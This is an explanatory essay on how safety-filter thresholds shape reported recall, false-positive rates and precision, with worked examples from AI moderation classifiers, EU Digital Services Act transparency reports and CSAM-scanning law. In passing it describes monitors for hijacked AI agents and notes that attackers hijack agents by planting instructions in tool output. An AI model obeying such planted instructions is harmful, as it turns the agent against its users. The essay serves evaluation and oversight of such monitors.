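# Should regulators require AI safety filter claims to state their operating point?

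## How a filter's threshold determines its reported performance

A safety filter is an automated system that flags, blocks or reroutes content or requests it classifies as harmful. Video platforms run such filters on uploads to find terrorist propaganda, services with young users run them on messages to find fraud and bullying, and AI developers run them on requests sent to language models. Most filters give each item a score that rises with the estimated chance of harm, and act on every item whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

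A filter's threshold determines both its recall, the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the filter's operating point. A claim such as "blocks 99% of harmful content" gives at most one of these rates, and sometimes neither. Whether regulators should require more depends on what each figure measures and how much it can change while the filter itself stays the same.

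### Scores, thresholds and actions

According to its guide, OpenAI's free moderation service gives each text or image a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence, along with a yes-or-no flag. The developer then decides whether to hide the content, send it to a human reviewer, or act against the account that posted it. Developers can also ignore the flag and set their own threshold on the scores, though OpenAI warns that such custom policies may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Two customers can therefore run the same classifier at quite different operating points.

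Google DeepMind builds filters of this kind for its Gemini models, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out how the threshold works there. Their filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model while it processes a request, and its job is to spot people seeking help with cyberattacks. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold τ, the system can run a mitigation instead of simply continuing to generate an answer. The researchers chose τ by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. They also tested a version with two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, requests above the upper one count as attacks, and a larger language model decides the cases in between. (Such a system still has a single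 recall and a single FPR, which one has to measure on the whole arrangement and not on the probe.)

Other operators weigh the errors differently. *Silicon Dating* (2020), a study of classifiers that tell recycled electronic devices from new ones, acknowledges that its threshold assumes both errors are equally serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes classifiers that the company deliberately set to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. None of these choices is a mistake, because a threshold depends on how serious the operator judges each error to be, and reasonable operators will disagree about that.

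### Four outcomes and the figures built from them

An item is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a filter screens a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and flags 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate, or FPR).

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
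|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 (false positives, FP) | 989,901 (true negatives, TN) | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of harmful items that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
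| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the filter flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.94% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged items that are harmless | FP / (TP + FP) | 99.06% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items that the filter classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all items | 99.0% |
| Flag rate | Share of all items that the filter flags | (TP + FP) / all items | 1.01% |
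| Prevalence | Share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.01% |

All the figures in the right-hand column describe the same filter on the same day. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests and flags about 105 harmless ones for each harmful one it catches. Its accuracy is 99.0%, which is lower than that of a filter that flags nothing. Such a filter gets all 999,900 harmless requests right and the 100 harmful ones wrong, for an accuracy of 99.99%. When harmful requests are this rare, accuracy measures little except how seldom a filter flags harmless ones.

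Recall alone is also easy to inflate, since a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose measuring the share of deepfake fraud attempts that a defence stops in time, but they advise against reporting this measure alone because a system could score well by intervening in every call.

The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, and in everyday speech "false positives" can mean either. The false-positive rate divides the 9,999 wrong flags by all harmless requests, which gives 1%, while the false discovery rate divides them by all flagged requests, which gives 99%. A provider that announces an "error rate" of 1% may have computed the false-positive rate while its readers assume that only 1% of its flags are wrong.

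Such a mix-up entered public debate in Britain in February 2018, when the government announced a tool for finding videos by Daesh (Islamic State). The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* said that the tool detected 94% of Daesh propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and that if it analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need human review. Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reported that the Home Office and the developer, ASI Data Science, had since admitted that the review figure was wrong. It counted only the videos that the tool would flag by mistake. Reviewers can't know in advance which flags are mistakes, so they have to check every flagged video, and the total depends on how much real propaganda people upload. Channel 4 estimated 150 reviews if the million videos included 100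 by Daesh, though a tool that detects 94% of them would require 144.

Fifty wrong flags in a million is a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.005%, so the "accuracy" in the announcement was one minus the FPR. The press release had in effect published an operating point, 94% recall at an FPR of 0.005%, but the label "accuracy" obscured this. At that operating point, about 65% of the flags would be correct if 100 videos in a million were propaganda, and about 16% if only 10 were. The filter may well be useful, but readers of the announcement had no good way to tell.

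### One filter at several thresholds

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, reports one filter's results at several thresholds. The filter is Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, which the researchers fine-tuned to write out its reasoning and then label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They tested it on nine public datasets. At the default threshold, where the model flags anything it rates more likely unsafe than safe, it had an average recall of 76.9%, an FPR of 15.3% and an accuracy of 80.6%. When the researchers tightened the threshold to keep the FPR at or below 5% or 1%, recall fell steeply. The last two columns below apply these average rates to the million requests in the earlier example.

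| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13.8% | 1% | about 14 | about 10,000 |
| Middle | 46.0% | 5% | 46 | about 50,000 |
| Default | 76.9% | 15.3% | about 77 | about 153,000 |

Some individual results were worse than the averages. On XSTest, a dataset built to include harmless text that resembles harmful text, recall fell from 97.4% at the default threshold to zero at a false positive rate of 1%.

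A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and rises as the threshold falls until it reaches the top right corner, where the filter flags everything. The Apple filter's curve would pass roughly through 13.8% recall at 1% FPR, 46.0% at 5%, and 76.9% at 15.3%. A classifier that assigned scores at random would produce a straight diagonal line between the two corners.

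Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, while improving the classifier raises the whole curve. Suppose a provider reports that recall has risen from 46% to 77% since last year. The Apple filter could produce the same increase by changing only its threshold, but it would also produce three times as many wrong flags. Readers can tell whether the classifier improved or the threshold changed only if they also know the FPR.

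### What the area under the curve leaves out

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. As *Silicon Dating* explains, this area is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive item (here, a harmful one) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for a random one, whatever the prevalence, and recommends it for unbalanced datasets for that reason. The AUROC seems sound for comparing how well two classifiers rank items, but it averages over all thresholds, while a filter in use has only one, usually at the far left of the plot.

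A filter can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at a low FPR, because the part of the plot below an FPR of 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose a classifier gives its highest scores to 1% of harmless items and ranks every harmful item just below them, above all the other harmless items. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at any threshold that keeps the FPR below 1%, it catches no harmful items.

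Real classifiers show milder forms of this. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, letting a model reason before it answered generally improved accuracy and AUROC but reduced recall at an FPR of 1%. For the fine-tuned safety filter, recall at that point was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. The researchers traced the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 for both correct and incorrect answers. In one example, the model's estimate that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. A stricter threshold cannot remove such errors when safe prompts score as high as harmful ones. There were exceptions, such as a set of Covid-19 questions where the task was to detect fabricated answers and reasoning gave much better recall at 1% FPR. Still, a buyer who chose between the two versions by AUROC could easily pick the one that performs worse at a low FPR.

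Two filters can also have nearly the same AUROC and very different operating points. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports tests of a published monitor for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as e-mail or payment services. An attacker can hijack such an agent by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. The researchers ran the monitor's prompt on an open language model and a commercial one, and the AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934. Under the monitor's own decision rule, both versions flagged close to 90% of the hijacked sessions, but the open model wrongly flagged 17.3% of benign sessions and the commercial one 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about one flag in ten would be right with the open model and about one in three with the commercial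 one.

A filter with a perfect AUROC can still have a poorly chosen threshold. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, evaluated a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. ImproveIT Solutions, a software company, commissioned and funded the study, and all the test messages were synthetic. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score ranked every harmful case above every harmless one, giving an AUROC of 1.000. The service still missed 14.4% of the harmful cases, because Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only when the service recommended acting on it, and for those cases it did not.

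### Why precision falls when harm is rare

Precision depends on prevalence, and the dependence follows directly from the table of outcomes. Write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the FPR. Of all items, a share πR is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is harmless and flagged. Hence

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The denominator is the flag rate. Dividing right flags by wrong ones gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

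right flags / wrong flags = (harmful items / harmless items) × (R / F).

In the million-request example, a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 95, the ratio of the filter's recall to its FPR. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so they end at about 1 to 105. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the FPR would have to fall to roughly 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500. By the same formula, the flag rate nearly equals the FPR when harm is very rare, so an operator can get a fair estimate of its FPR from its flag rate without labelling anything.

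R and F do not depend on π, so adding harmless requests of the same kinds as before changes neither rate, but it lowers precision. The same filter, with 95% recall and 1% FPR, would have 91% precision if a tenth of the requests were harmful, and 99% on a test set that was half harmful.

The share of attacks in a test set is usually much closer to half than to one in ten thousand. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. One detector the team trained had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and an FPR of 19.2%. The formula gives it a precision of about 80% on the team's test pool, where about half the samples are attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision falls to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one, and at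 0.1% it falls to 0.4%.

Small test sets also make reported performance less certain. The service that Tuzhykov studied flagged none of the harmless English messages in the category of authorised push payment fraud, where a criminal persuades someone to send money. Its precision on the balanced test set was therefore 100%. But the set held only 234 English messages, about half of them harmless, and finding no false positives in a sample that small is compatible with a true FPR of up to 3.2%. Using that upper limit and the lower limit for recall, Tuzhykov calculated that precision could be as low as 19.5% at a prevalence of 1%.

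The same dependence affects summary figures that include precision. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one performance number per category for its moderation model, the area under the precision-recall curve. The values run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that gap may come from different shares of harmful items in the test data, which the document does not give. Developers also cannot work out from the document the model's recall or FPR at the threshold where it flags content.

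### When recall and the false-positive rate move too

Recall and the FPR stay the same as prevalence changes only if the mix of items within each class also stays the same. Harmless items differ greatly in how much they resemble harmful ones. The trained detector of Abbasi and colleagues flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are benign sessions that look suspicious. At the same threshold and a 2% attack rate, its calculated precision was 11.7% when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives.

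The Home Office's 99.995% figure had the same weakness. Channel 4 noted that the government had measured it on a random sample of videos, and asked whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian conflict more often. The developer's representative did not know. An FPR averaged over a million ordinary videos is nearly irrelevant to a journalist who posts footage of the conflict.

Recall also depends on the mix of harmful items. In Tuzhykov's results, recall was 95.1% for messages from perpetrators but 63.6% for third-party reports of harm in progress. At the same threshold, recall would be about 79% on a platform whose harmful traffic was split evenly between the two.

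Medical researchers have long known this problem as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio of recall to FPR was 3.8 in patients with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in patients with lower pressure. It also cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which a pooled analysis found that specificity (one minus the FPR) fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Prevalence should not in principle affect specificity, but populations with more disease tend to contain different patients. In a 2005 response to a critique of ROC analysis, Fawcett and Flach argued that the curves can be expected to hold under changing class proportions in one broad type of problem but not in another. It is probably unwise to assume that safety filters belong to the first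 type, because a wave of some new scam raises prevalence and changes what the harmful messages look like at the same time.

### What "blocks 99%" would have to specify

A provider could truthfully label the filter in the million-request example "99%" for at least three reasons. It lets 99% of harmless requests through, its accuracy is 99.0%, and its precision on a balanced test set would be 99.0%. But it blocks only 95% of harmful requests, and 99% of the requests it flags are harmless. Even if "99%" does mean recall, the share of harmful requests blocked, the figure alone doesn't show whether the provider reached it with a better classifier or by lowering the threshold.

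A filter's reported false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, which allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. In a single test run, the false positive rate was 1.51% if only blocks counted as flags and 11.70% if referrals counted as well. The filter referred 68.5% of the test traffic, most of it attacks, to a person. Reporting only the lower rate would leave out this review workload, which few organisations could afford to staff.

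A provider could make a fuller claim in several ways. It could state the operating point in use, which describes the filter as users encounter it but makes two filters hard to rank if one has higher recall and the other a lower FPR. It could state recall at a fixed FPR, such as 1%, which makes ranking easy but may describe a threshold nobody uses. Or it could publish the whole ROC curve, on which readers can find the operating point only if the provider marks it. Each option would also require some description of the test items and of what counts as a flag, and anyone who wants to know how many flags are wrong in practice also needs the prevalence. Regulators would need to decide which of these figures, and how much of this context, must accompany a claim like "blocks 99%" before anyone can compare or check it.

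## Platform moderation reports under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the main EU law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, already requires online platforms to publish figures on how well their filters work. It has applied to nearly all online services that handle such content since February 2024. For the second half of 2025, the largest platforms had to report accuracy, precision and recall on a common template for the first time. If the three figures describe the same test set, anyone can work out the filter's false-positive rate from them. The rules therefore come close to requiring an operating point, but the platforms seem to have measured quite different things.

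### What the law and the templates require

Article 15(1)(e) of the Act requires providers that use automated means to moderate content to describe the tools, their purposes and any safeguards, and to give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official EU language.

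The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains a spreadsheet for numbers, a form for free text, and instructions for both. In the spreadsheet, providers enter accuracy, precision and recall as numbers between 0 and 1, with separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The instructions give no formulas for these measures and don't specify which items a provider should test its filter on. The spreadsheet has no row for the threshold or the false positive rate.

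The free-text form goes somewhat further by requiring providers to describe, in at most 5,000 characters, the input criteria behind their indicators and the method of calculation. It lists the FPR among examples that providers may choose to discuss. Other fields require a qualitative description of the tools' parameters, which could include a threshold, and a measure of users' exposure to content that breaks the law or the platform's own rules, such as its share of all views. A provider could fully document its operating point within these rules, but it could probably also comply with a few general paragraphs.

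The instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but recall depends on the violating items that a filter missed and therefore did not remove. Among automatically removed items alone, recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision. To report meaningful figures, a provider has to include other items, and the regulation does not specify which ones.

A filter's reported recall depends heavily on which violating posts the platform counts. Suppose 10,000 posts on a platform break its rules. Automated filters remove 5,000 of them, moderators remove another 1,000 after user complaints, and nobody finds the other 4,000. The filters' recall is 50% if the platform counts all violating posts, but 83% if it counts only those that were removed. The lower figure is the one that matters to users, but it is expensive because the platform can estimate it only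 by having people label a random sample of everything on the service. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a sample of 100,000 posts will contain only about 100 violations.

### What eight platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports on the new template from eight large social media platforms, covering July to December 2025. It checks them against the Commission's instructions and against 630 million records in the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms must log each moderation decision with its reasons. All eight platforms had compliance problems. The table gives the overall figures the platforms reported for their automated moderation, converted to percentages.

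| Platform | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 52% | 96% | 100% |
| Instagram | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Pinterest | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| Snapchat | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| TikTok | 93.8% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| X | 98.65% | 99.8% | 98.84% |
| YouTube | 0.15% | 86.35% | 98.92% |
| YouTube (ads) | 99.96% | 96.27% | 97.7% |

Taken at face value, YouTube's figures mean that its filters classify 98.92% of items correctly but catch 0.15% of the violating ones (their recall). This is possible if violations are rare. YouTube entered ranges in this part of the template, so the single values in the table may be midpoints or endpoints. The gap is smaller for Facebook, whose accuracy rounds to 100% and whose recall is 52%.

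The breakdown by language was incomplete and inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. LinkedIn's case is unclear, because Trujillo and colleagues elsewhere list it among the platforms that reported by country. Some platforms had a reasonable excuse. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, and the Commission's instructions exclude image-only violations from the language figures, which probably covers much of what Pinterest removes.

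Earlier reports suggest that the missing breakdowns would have mattered. In Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which predates the template, the accuracy of automated moderation on Google Maps ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Meta later reversed from 5.9% (Slovenian) to 24.7% (Maltese) of its automated actions on posts and other ordinary user content.

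It is also unclear which decisions the platforms counted as automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the Transparency Database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, although it reported making practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues graded the reports for formatting, consistency and completeness, and Facebook, Instagram and X shared the top score of 4.67 out of 5. The grading did not cover whether "recall" means the same thing in each report.

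### What the figures imply about the test sets

One can check whether a platform's reported accuracy A, precision P and recall R are consistent with each other, assuming that all three describe the same filter on the same set of items. The results below are new calculations from those figures, and neither the platforms nor Trujillo and colleagues published them.

Let π be the prevalence of violating items in that set. The filter misses a share π(1 − R) of all items, and correctly flags a share πR. For every P right flags there are 1 − P wrong ones, so wrong flags make up a share πR(1 − P)/P. The misses and the wrong flags together are all the errors, which are 1 − A of the total. Hence

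π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

Dividing the wrong flags by the share of items that are harmless gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = πR(1 − P)/P ÷ (1 − π).

For LinkedIn, errors are 1% of all items, and the bracket is 0.13 + 0.0178 = 0.1478. The implied prevalence is therefore 0.01/0.1478, or about 7%, and the implied FPR is about 0.1%.

| Platform | Implied prevalence | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|
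| Facebook | about 1% or less | 0.03% or less |
| Instagram | about 2% or less | 0.05% or less |
| LinkedIn | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 145% (impossible) | none |
| TikTok | 96% | 62% |
| X | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| YouTube (ads) | 59% | 5.5% |

(The Facebook and Instagram figures are upper limits, because both platforms seem to have rounded to whole percentages, so that an accuracy of 100% could be anything from 99.5% upwards.)

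If the figures for each platform describe a single set, 96% of the TikTok videos and 75% of the X posts in those sets broke the rules. These shares are implausibly high for ordinary traffic, so the sets must consist mostly of material that somebody had already removed or found suspicious. The sets behind Facebook's and Instagram's figures look more like ordinary traffic. TikTok's recall, at 93.8%, is far higher than Facebook's, at 52%, but Facebook may simply have attempted the harder measurement.

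Precision is no easier to compare, because it depends on the share of posts that break the rules. X's precision is 99.8% and Facebook's is 96%. Facebook's figures imply that at most about 1% of its posts broke the rules. At that rate, the recall and false positive rate implied for X would give a precision of about 63%.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items. It missed 5% of violating items, and 6% of the items it flagged were not violations, so these errors make up at most 5% and 6% of all items. Total errors can therefore be no more than 11%, and accuracy no less than 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. The platform runs several moderation systems, and the overall figures may be averages over them. That would explain the gap only if Snapchat averaged the three measures over different systems or with different weights, because an ordinary average would also give an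 accuracy of at least 89%. The 84% may also come from a version that the company has since revised, as Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original report on 1 April 2026.

These calculations can be sensitive to rounding. TikTok's figures imply a false positive rate of 62%, but rounding in their last digit alone would allow anything from about 42% to 100%.

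### How TikTok and YouTube may have arrived at their figures

According to Social Media Today, TikTok's public account of its report said that automated systems had dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were confirmed as correct. TikTok gave the same figures on the template as its "recall" and "precision". TikTok can count only the violating content it knows about, so its "recall" is probably the share of removals made by automation, which corresponds to the 83% in the earlier example.

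TikTok's reported accuracy of 91.8% fits this reading. If the set contained only removed videos and the moderators' removals were all correct, a recall of 93.8% and a precision of 97.6% would give an accuracy of 91.7%. Every harmless video in such a set would be one that TikTok wrongly removed, so the FPR would be 100% by construction. The implied 62% should therefore not be read as an estimate of how TikTok treats ordinary posts.

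Automation's share of removals can rise while moderation gets worse. If filters remove 94 violating videos and moderators remove six, automation's share is 94%. If the moderators then find only three, the share rises to 97%, even though the filters are the same and three more violating videos stay online. Such a drop in human removals is plausible. Drecksler (2026) notes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok's moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026.

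The second round of reports using the template came out in August 2026, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists them for most of the largest services. Drecksler reports that automated systems accounted for 94.1% of the roughly 104 million removals in TikTok's report, nearly the same as the 93.8% in the previous half-year. Neither percentage measures what the filters missed.

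The template may also have changed what TikTok calls accuracy. For the first half of 2025, before the template applied, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. In its next report, the figure was 91.8%. It seems much more likely that TikTok changed its method of calculation than that its share of wrong decisions rose tenfold in six months.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is harder to explain, but YouTube may have entered its Violative View Rate in the row for recall. This rate estimates the share of video views that go to content that breaks YouTube's rules, excluding spam. YouTube draws a random sample of views and has reviewers judge the videos. Google's report for the first half of 2025 gave this rate for YouTube instead of accuracy, precision or recall. The rate for the second quarter of 2025 was 0.14% to 0.15%, close to the "recall" in the next report.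 YouTube also publishes the rate as a range, as it did with its figures in the template.

This is a guess based on matching numbers, and YouTube might instead have counted only removals made without human involvement. But the literal reading is that YouTube's filters miss more than 998 of every 1,000 violating videos, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content it acts on. If the guess is right, the implied prevalence and FPR for YouTube in the table above are meaningless.

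The Violative View Rate is useful, but it cannot replace recall. It falls when filters catch more violating videos, but also when people upload fewer of them or when fewer users watch the ones that get through. It does not measure wrongful removals.

The same report shows that better documentation is feasible. For Google Maps, Google had people evaluate a random sample of user contributions and found that the automated decision was right 88% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. Readers know what the sample was and how uncertain the figure is, but they would need the recall and the FPR to tell how many of the errors were missed violations and how many were wrongful removals.

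### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Before the template, Meta's indicator of accuracy was the "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta calls this a rough indicator because some restored content did break the rules and some wrongly removed content is never restored.

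The overall rate of 4.1% is lower than the rate for any single language on Facebook, where the minimum was 5.9%. The language rates cover only ordinary user content on Facebook, while the overall rate covers everything on which automated systems acted, including accounts. On Facebook, these systems closed 105 million accounts in the period and removed 19 million pieces of ordinary content. Meta seldom reversed account closures, so they probably explain the lower overall rate.

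Appeal figures can also make the same removals look accurate or error-prone, depending on the denominator. The table uses Meta's counts of ordinary content it removed from Facebook in the EU, either automatically or by human decision.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Restored, share of complaints | Restored, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
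| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17% | 4.0% |
| All ordinary content | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Judged by the success of complaints, Meta's cybersecurity removals are far worse than its bullying removals. Judged by the share of removals it reversed, they are better. Neither comparison establishes which kind of removal is more often wrong, because only 2.6% of cybersecurity removals led to a complaint, against 23% for bullying, and nobody knows how many of the other users had a good case. (Some complaints also concern removals from earlier periods, so the percentages are approximate.)

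Reversal figures circulate widely without the total number of moderation decisions. Google Shopping overturned 71% of the decisions for which it had finished reviewing sellers' appeals, but these reversals amounted to less than 0.05% of all its automated decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent out-of-court dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports nearly 50 million reversed moderation decisions, which is hard to interpret without the total. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied logged 630 million decisions in half a year.

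Appeals are even less informative about recall, because they exclude violating posts that nobody reports. People who report a post can complain if Facebook leaves it up. In the first half of 2025 they did so 1.9 million times, which led to about 190,000 removals.

### Counting actions or evaluating them

Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a former trust and safety data scientist at Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the DSA requires the wrong metrics. Davy distinguishes operational metrics, which count things such as removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics such as precision, recall and prevalence, which require a person to judge whether the platform's decisions were right.

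Davy's main example is Meta's enforcement against nudity and sexual content in late 2024, when the number of actions roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more such content, the filters might have improved, or Meta might have begun to block more innocent posts. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests at least some extra wrongful blocking. The counts can't show how much, because people vary so much in their willingness to appeal. Meta could settle the question by having reviewers judge a random sample of its removals.

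According to Davy, the DSA relies on counts because the Commission started from what companies already published. Its 2020 consultation asked firms which metrics they included in their voluntary reports, and the list in the final law is very similar. Davy treats the accuracy indicators in Article 15(1)(e) as the one exception, but considers what platforms have published under it essentially meaningless. Davy says the implementing act addressed the format of reports, not the definitions of metrics.

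The template supports only part of this. It explicitly requires precision and recall for each type of system, as well as a measure of exposure to violating content, which is close to what Davy means by prevalence. So the EU now requires versions of all three of Davy's evaluation metrics for automated removals, though the required figures still exclude mistakes by human moderators. But Davy is right that the Commission did not define the metrics, and the first reports suggest that this was the more important omission. Readers could calculate the FPR from precision, recall and the prevalence of violating items if all three were measured on ordinary traffic, but when the numbers come from unknown and possibly different sets of items, the calculation can show only that something is wrong with them.

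Companies have long had better figures than they publish. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, under-blocking and over-blocking for the classifiers that screen searches and prompts on Bing, its search engine. In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish precision and recall, and warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) highlighted the group's finding that Facebook's method for auditing accuracy was well designed, if carried out as described. By Davy's account, the company was non-committal about the metrics and argued that ambiguous cases would complicate them.

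Meta has now published some figures of the kind that Davy complains it never released. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a worldwide precision for all removals, human and automated, of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Under the DSA, Meta reported 96% for automated removals on Facebook and a slightly higher 97% on Instagram. The difference in scope may explain the discrepancy, but readers cannot check.

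Meta added that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Since most content is harmless, this is roughly an upper limit on the FPR. About one removal in ten was a mistake, but the chance that an ordinary post would be wrongly removed was less than one in a thousand. Both rates matter to a debate about free expression. But Meta counted hundreds of billions of posts and comments in that quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

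Averages over a quarter or half-year can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025, while the company described its mistake rate as otherwise consistent.

Facebook's point about ambiguous cases has some merit. If reviewers disagree on whether a post breaks the rules, recall and precision depend on who does the labelling. For example, in the same 2026 report, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's next reports will also use AI tools to help measure prevalence, so a new model could shift the figure too.

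But platforms should still publish the figures, along with the labelling method. Meta has published prevalence estimates with an explanation of how it labels posts. A platform could also have two reviewers label each sampled post independently and report how often they agree. This would give readers some idea of how much of a change in recall or precision comes from the filter and how much from the reviewers.

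## Accuracy rules for detecting child abuse material in the EU and the UK

Different accuracy rules apply to filters that search private messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A wrong flag can lead to a police report about an innocent user's photographs, and a miss can leave a child with an abuser. EU law allows messaging services to scan voluntarily and requires them to report one error figure afterwards. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, can order a service to use a scanning tool only if an assessor has already judged the tool accurate enough. Neither the EU rules nor Ofcom's draft standards set a maximum false-positive rate (FPR) or a minimum recall.

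### The EU's temporary permission to scan

Providers of webmail and messaging services use two main techniques. Hash matching compares a digital signature of each image or video with a database of signatures of verified CSAM, so it finds only known material. Classifiers estimate whether an image that is in no database is CSAM, or whether a conversation looks like grooming, in which an adult approaches a child in order to abuse them sexually. (EU law calls this solicitation.)

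In December 2020 the EU's confidentiality rules for electronic communications began to cover these services, and providers could no longer rely on general data-protection law to justify voluntary scanning. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 gave them a temporary exemption, which legislators later extended to 3 April 2026. The Commission then proposed extending it by two more years, but the European Parliament rejected the proposal in March 2026 by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption expired.

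Providers had no EU exemption for almost four months, until the European Parliament and Council adopted a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, on 24 July 2026. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) applies until 3 April 2028 and excludes audio and all end-to-end encrypted communications, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

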